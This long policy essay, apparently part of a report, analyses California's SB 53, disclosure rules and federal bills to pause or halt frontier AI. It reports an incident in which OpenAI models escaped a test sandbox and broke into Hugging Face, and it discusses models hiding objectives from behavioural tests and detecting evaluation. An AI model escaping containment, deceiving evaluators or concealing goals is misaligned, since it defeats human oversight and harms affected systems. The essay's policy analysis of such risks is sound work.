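*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is the fullest official statement of the case for disclosure. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom requested it from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

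Bommasani and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for proof may be unprepared if capabilities jump. Experts disagreed widely about which mistake was more likely. Some thought dangers such as AI-enabled biological attacks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

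The group proposed *evidence-generating policy*, meaning rules that produce information to guide later rules. If companies must report accidents, for example, officials can learn which kinds are common before deciding what to forbid. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies use their expertise to manage risks and independent people check their claims.

Two historical cases explain the second half of that phrase. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which left consumers uninformed and weakened state efforts to protect them. Energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally, and the group saw this as a reason for outside assessment. The group did not accuse AI companies of similar motives, but it wanted laws that would work even if some companies were not fully candid.

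Bommasani and colleagues counted forecasts and simulations as evidence, so their approach did not require waiting for a disaster. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do. They warned that evidence about weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the three months between their draft and the final version. Their examples of successful regulation were pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, all of which involve binding standards as well as disclosure. None of their eight principles concerns the pace of development, and they took no position on any bill.

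### What SB 53 took from the report

Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 within weeks of the report's publication. The resulting law follows the report closely on what companies must disclose, but less closely on who checks those disclosures.

| Principle in the California Report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies publish information about their systems | Requires safety frameworks and transparency reports |
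| Authorities collect reports of adverse events | Requires incident reports, mostly after death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Protects staff responsible for critical safety risks |
| Officials revise thresholds as technology changes | Requires a yearly review, but only the legislature can change them |
| Third parties evaluate risks | Requires companies to describe any outside evaluation, but not to obtain one |

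*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the late amendments that removed SB 53's audits also narrowed which employees the whistleblower section protects. SB 53 therefore relies more on trust than on verification. The experts had recommended independent checks, so the removal of the audits suggests that legislators did not simply follow their advice.

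Politics also affected the choice of disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2025) wrote that the new state bills focused on transparency partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise after that bill's veto. Wiener had first tried to ban dangerous releases. He may have come to see disclosure as the better starting point, or only as the most he could get signed.

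### Making companies plan

Regulators in other industries faced a similar lack of knowledge long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained when it makes sense for a government to regulate a company's planning instead of its actions or results.

When a regulator knows a method that works for every company, it can require that method, such as a particular filter on every chimney. This approach fails when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all, or when the regulator knows less than they do.

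If a regulator can measure the result, for example by testing smoke, it may set a maximum level of pollution and let each company decide how to meet it. This approach fails when the harm is rare, delayed or expensive to detect.

When both approaches fail, the regulator can order each company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and keep records. American seafood processors have worked this way since the 1990s. A tuna processor, for example, identifies the toxin that forms in warm fish as a hazard, sets a maximum storage temperature, logs the temperature, and holds back any batch that gets too warm. Inspectors can check the plan and logs without testing every fish.

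Frontier AI fits the third approach fairly well. No safeguard works reliably enough for a legislature to prescribe it, and officials can't judge safety by counting catastrophes. Suppose a company's precautions cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. Its chance of going ten years without one would rise only from about 82 percent (0.98^10) to 90 percent (0.99^10), so officials could learn very little from such a decade about whether the company was careful. SB 53 instead requires the company to write down its danger thresholds and safeguards, and makes it liable if it ignores them.

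The comparison with seafood also shows what SB 53 lacks. Food inspectors visit factories and know roughly how much toxin makes people ill, so they can recognise a bad plan. California has no inspectors for AI models and no agreed level of danger to compare a plan with. A seafood processor that makes its customers ill also soon loses them, whereas an AI company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so its plan needs closer outside checks.

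### Plans that companies write for themselves

The most obvious objection to disclosure duties is that a company can comply by promising little. Defenders reply that companies understand their models better than legislators do. They can also point out that many developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53. The law added penalties for departing from them.

The first public accusation under SB 53 tested that contribution. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

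OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework, which supports the case for disclosure. But OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous promise and supplied the interpretation under which it had kept it. An Attorney General who disagreed would have had to persuade a court.

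California could reduce this problem by requiring more precise frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report whose lead writer was Singer, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state makes as it implements SB 53. The report defends the law as "a critical first step" and says it should not be the last. That defense is well informed but not impartial, since Singer also helped write the California Report.

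### What a passed test can establish

Companies base their published assurances mostly on tests of how a model behaves. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such tests cannot rule out the most serious dangers, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

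Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would behave perfectly in every test. If the model passes a hundred tests, the evaluator should still put the chance at 5 percent, because the model would have passed either way. Publishing the results would make the company look more careful, but the public would learn nothing about that danger. The worry has some evidence behind it, since the California Report had already cited evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them.

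Examining a model's internal activity may work better. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. The experimenters needed access to the model's weights and internal signals, which independent evaluators rarely get. SB 53 gives no one outside the company a right to that access.

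Defenders of disclosure can accept most of this. Seth and Sankarapu limit their claim to the most serious risks and agree that ordinary tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability. If a model completes a set of expert hacking tasks, it can hack, whatever its objectives. Publishing the test methods also lets critics see which dangers a company has not ruled out.

The objection weakens the case for conditional prohibitions more than the case for disclosure. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would have depended on many of the same tests, and a false pass would have allowed a dangerous release. A compute cap doesn't depend on any test of the model, so someone who accepts the objection and thinks models are likely to have hidden objectives has a reason to want a limit on pace. Seth and Sankarapu instead propose giving evaluators more access under existing voluntary agreements.

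### The first year under SB 53

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The public still can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the state's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027.

The most important test came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A law designed to gather evidence ought to capture this kind of event. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the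 state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

The breach injured nobody, and companies must report an incident only if it causes actual harm, except in certain cases of deception. The public learned of the breach because OpenAI announced it on 21 July, but a less open company could apparently have kept a similar one from the state without violating this duty.

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. They wrote that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to a letter quoted by City & State Pennsylvania (2026). That same month, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, including tighter cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

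California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

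California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press account mentions no claim under SB 53. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, so the penalties for 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum for one. But he also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, which could cost it much more.

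Bonta's complaint also raises doubts about how well disclosure has worked. He alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If that is right, the state still lacked basic facts about the most serious incident involving a Californian developer ten months after SB 53 took effect.

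This strengthens the objection that evidence may come too late. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* assumes that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern transformative AI, and so can't wait until the technology arrives. Defenders can reply that SB 53 has started that work by assigning a state office to receive reports, and that the breach exposed a flaw in the law before anyone was hurt.

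### From disclosure to stronger rules

If disclosure is a first step, it should lead to further regulation. Critics fear that a disclosure law will instead make further regulation less likely, by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem and giving companies a standard to defend against anything stricter.

New York's experience supports the critics, because without California's law to copy, Governor Hochul would have found it harder to offer a substitute for the ban on dangerous releases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, with similar bills in other states such as Michigan. Such a consensus can make a basic duty nearly universal, but it can also make stricter proposals look extreme.

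The Illinois law supports the case for starting with disclosure, because it shows that a disclosure law in one state need not prevent a stronger one in another. Illinois kept California's disclosure duties and added the audits that California had dropped. But legislators did not add the audits because of anything they had learned from disclosure. The California Report noted in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, that Illinois legislators were already considering yearly third-party audits. SB 53 had been in force for six months when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, and OpenAI did not announce the Hugging Face breach until two weeks after that.

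California offers better evidence that disclosure can lead to stricter requirements. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and they published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends mandatory testing by independent auditors, incident reports within 48 hours, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

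The report also recommends letting officials order an immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask the court to suspend it.

These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A series of cyberattacks by AI models, and the public alarm that followed, prompted the change. SB 53's reports may have informed officials privately, but the law did not require anyone to report the main event behind the recommendations.

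One proposal would go beyond safety duties and give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Depending on how legislators wrote it, this could become a limit on pace. The recommendations pair it with another disclosure duty, requiring developers to tell the state how much compute they use to automate AI development. Officials would need that figure to set a cap and check whether companies were obeying it.

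## Bills that would limit pace, and what their fate shows

California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement came more than three and a half years after the first prominent call for a pause. For most of that time, calls to limit pace appeared in open letters, not in the bills legislators were writing.

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause collected more than 30,000 signatures. No leading developer stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

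In October 2025, the institute published a shorter statement about *superintelligence*, AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. It called for a ban on developing such systems until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The ban would limit pace because even a developer that had proved its system safe would have to wait for public support.

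Polls suggested that many Americans agreed. In a July 2023 YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. Advocacy groups that favour regulation commissioned both surveys, and these answers don't show how many people would still want a slowdown if it gave China the lead.

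Congress did not take up either appeal at the time. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, was about testing. According to Congress Docket, it would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation program and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The text on congress.wiki lists "potential nationalization" among measures to prevent or manage superintelligence, but only for officials to study. In June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action after the bill's referral to committee.

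The first federal bill to limit pace appears to have been Senator Sanders's moratorium on new data centers, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), dated 25 March. In September, he and Representative Casar proposed to limit the models themselves. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Neither bill has come to a vote.

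### A pause, then a permanent ban

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start at 10^25 operations, a threshold the secretary of the new AI department would adjust every year, according to The Standard. The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the department is fully staffed and has issued its rules.

The president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving senior posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing minimal rules.

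Read literally, the ban on modifying covered systems during the pause would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. The bill needs an exception for repairs to avoid making some models more dangerous.

The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and accounts of the definition differ. In Sanders and Casar's summary, a system need only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, while Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes systems that exceed it across most tasks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific abilities, including speeding up AI research and getting into secured computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models got into secured systems at Hugging Face without permission in July. If one of those abilities were enough, the ban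 would apply to models that already exist.

Casar says the bill also bans "AI building AI", or recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would limit pace even if every system built this way passed its safety tests, because developers would lose a faster way to build models.

To enforce this, the bill would require companies that build advanced AI to hold a federal charter and give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. Executives who violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. The department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This power to halt systems would remain after the pause ended.

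The Senate bill, S. 5493, is before the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, is before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. AP described the legislation as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

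Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the House bill, plans a separate Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. This too would limit pace if developers had to wait for those safeguards no matter how careful they were.

### Powers to stop a dangerous model

The two bipartisan bills of July 2026 would let officials stop a model without limiting what a safe developer could do.

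Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It combines incident reports and outside audits with an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power reaches further than the EU's Article 93, which deals with models on the market. The secretary could stop a training run, or stop a company from using an unreleased model to write code for the next one. But the secretary would first have to find that the risk was imminent, which would exclude a danger that might emerge two models later.

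The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that a combined package might reach the floor in December, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Instead, the sponsors began to diverge. The original bill would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those requirements could show how much AI is speeding up AI research, but they would not slow it. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan has not published bill text.

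Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day. The order would apply to a system that had caused an incident, so it would not limit how fast the company develops its next model.

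The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so it could escape the bill at first unless officials treated successive versions as one system.

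Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. The bill is still with the Homeland Security Committee.

| Proposal | What it would do | Kind of rule | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause work above 10^25 operations, then ban superintelligence | Limit on pace, with a halt power | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| Data center moratorium | Stop new construction until Congress legislates | Limit on pace, through an input | Referred to committee in March |
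| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Limit on pace | Planned |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and reports, and allow emergency orders | Safety floors, disclosure duties, halt power | In committee; rewrite in outline only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require shutdown capability and allow shutdown orders | Safety floor, disclosure duty, halt power | In committee |

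### What the developers asked for

Companies that such a law would restrict also called for a slower pace. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, Scientific American reported. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

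It is easier to agree that development should slow down than to agree on a law. Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's central clause would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

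On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators with the same access as employees. He also proposed a conditional prohibition, under which companies could train or deploy more capable models only if their safeguards had improved too.

The remaining proposal from Anthropic's CEO would limit pace by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. The wait would apply even if the new model had passed every test. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

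How much the wait would slow a company depends on how much the company relies on its newest model to build the next one. Suppose a developer produces a model every 180 days and can't start on the next one without the last one's help. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to between 240 and 270 days and cut the number of models per year by a quarter to a third. The effect would be much smaller if an older model could do most of the same work. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In the same example, that would cut the number of models per year by about 7 percent.

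OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits would rise as safeguards improved and as people became more capable. They would therefore depend mostly on safeguards, though a developer with perfect safeguards might still have to wait for human abilities to catch up. OpenAI asked other developers to make the same commitment.

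Both companies had also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if safety or security progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The companies gave something up by delaying, but they could resume whenever they chose.

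Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts and that he and Sanders had a bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### One city's ban and dozens of data center votes

One American legislature, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, has banned superintelligence. The ban, passed in November 2026, covers AI that vastly outperforms any human and can improve itself without human help.

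Councilmember Dave Rollo, who wrote the city's superintelligence ban, told IPM's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* that the city can't currently enforce it because experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence. The council had already removed possible fines for users and a clause requiring 95 percent of eligible voters to agree to any repeal. Rollo hoped that hundreds of cities would copy the ordinance and force state and federal legislators to respond. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, called the ordinance "pointless" and compared it to banning drugs that are "too strong" without defining the term.

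Bloomington's experience is weak evidence about legislatures that host AI companies, because its council had little to lose if a developer stayed away and did not expect its ban to restrict anyone. The ban does show that legislators can prohibit a capability before they know how to measure it.

Local limits on data centers can block construction. Voters approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centers in November, according to Crowell & Moring. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the number at about 33 and attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A developer can often build in another county, so a local refusal raises costs more than it limits the size of models. But if enough places refused, computing power would become scarce and training would slow, whatever the voters' reasons.

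Polls show the same difference in motives. In a survey by The Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier. An exit poll found that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor for 56 percent of voters. Neither figure measures support for a cap on training.

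### What each explanation predicted

Leading developers had asked for a slower pace, so the autumn of 2026 was a rough test of why earlier laws did not limit it. The four explanations predict different results.

If industry opposition was the main obstacle, a limit on pace should have become much easier to pass once the companies changed their position, and a bill containing one should at least have reached a committee vote with their support. If legal limits were the obstacle, that change should have mattered little in the states, but Congress, which has more power to impose a cap, should have been freer to act. If legislators feared foreign rivals, they should have kept rejecting domestic caps until China accepted one, while trying to slow China down. If they wanted evidence before setting limits, they should have responded to the Hugging Face breach with better reporting, more audits and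 powers to act on the findings.

The main federal result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, hire outside auditors or evaluators, and make independent board committees responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). California had enacted its laws on voluntary verification earlier that month. By early December, neither the federal government nor any state had capped the pace of development.

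This is surprising on the simplest version of the lobbying explanation, but the companies had not supported a cap. A defender of that explanation can say they got what suited them, a document that, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, let them "press ahead" and police themselves. Amodei wants legislation as well, because one company that abandons its voluntary commitments can endanger the public. The episode therefore counts against the idea that developers had only to stop objecting for a cap to be adopted, but it does not show what would happen if they campaigned for a cap as hard as they campaigned against SB 1047.

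The legal explanation fits the fact that the serious proposals for a pause and a ban were in Congress, but it doesn't explain why Congress failed to pass even a disclosure law. California's agencies also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement despite the legal risk.

Fear of foreign rivals predicted more of what happened. Amodei rejected a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and Representative Sam Liccardo said that competition with China was the argument he heard against safety rules. Congress was also much closer to limiting China's computing power than America's. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Many members were evidently willing to restrict compute when the limits fell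 on a foreign rival. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had added to the pressure for restrictions, so the timing was partly accidental.

OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a cautious developer slow down without losing ground to a careless one. A federal cap would solve that problem among American companies but not with foreign competitors, so people have a reason to want one only if they worry more about competition from Google than from China.

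The bills fit the evidence-first explanation fairly well. After the breach, legislators from both parties proposed incident reports, independent audits and shutdown powers, and Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The accord fits less well. Under it, the internal teams and outside auditors report to a company's own board, so legislators may learn little from them.

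### Eighty days, a divided industry and a hostile president

Only 80 days passed between Amodei's first essay and 1 December. The California legislature took 204 days to pass SB 1047, and negotiations on the EU AI Act took years. The House had one week of business left in September before a break that lasted until after the elections. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the break and vote on AI safeguards, but he had already said that AI legislation could not be rushed. None of the explanations implied that there would be a cap by December, so the lack of one is weak evidence for any of them.

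Trump opposed limits on the pace of AI development. Two days after Amodei's essay, he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. A Republican who privately favoured a pause had to consider that backing one would mean a public fight with the president, who would probably veto the bill. His opposition could have kept such limits from becoming law even if lobbying, the courts and China had not mattered.

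The industry was also less united than the September statements suggested. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's detailed proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The companies that write publicly about a cap on training compute are not necessarily those with the most to lose from it. A cap would also hurt companies that sell computing power, including Nvidia, whose chief executive had cultivated a close relationship with Trump.

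It is also unclear what the essayists would accept in a statute. A chief executive risks nothing by calling for a slower pace if he expects Congress to do nothing. Anthropic's October draft included a narrow halt power, and six weeks later the company's chief executive proposed a compulsory waiting period. He may have changed his mind, responded to the backlash, or left the waiting period out of a bill that he hoped to pass. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office used the companies' earlier promises to halt or pause as an argument for the ban. The companies have yet to endorse a bill that would make those promises legally binding on everyone.

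### What the November elections make testable

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Their leaders will decide which bills get hearings, so they will have one less excuse for inaction. Lieu joins the House leadership, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, enters the House. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed his own ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

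A cap would still need Republican votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Democrats would need at least 31 more votes in the House, if they win no more seats there, and 11 more in the Senate.

We can therefore learn more from what the new Congress debates than from what it enacts. If Democratic committees advance the FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders but never schedule a vote on the Sanders-Casar pause, Republican control cannot have been the only reason the pause stalled. Committee amendments would be even more informative. A member could offer Amodei's waiting period as an amendment, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have to support it, oppose it or say nothing. Another could offer a cap that takes effect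 only when China adopts the same limit. Members whose real objection is foreign competition should find that version much easier to support.

Votes on final passage will be harder to interpret, because a representative who expects a veto can vote for a popular cap without having to deal with its effects. Lobbyists who also expect a veto may not press hard against the bill.

Trump cannot veto state laws. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, which gives both cautious and ambitious legislators more places to try to pass AI laws. If those states copy the Illinois law and leave out any cap, their lawyers' advice and the companies' letters will help to show why. California may provide the clearest test, since its agencies have already listed a power to cap recursive self-improvement alongside audits and an emergency shutdown. If the legislature keeps the audits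 and drops the cap, the drafting record will for the first time show a limit on pace and the date it was removed.
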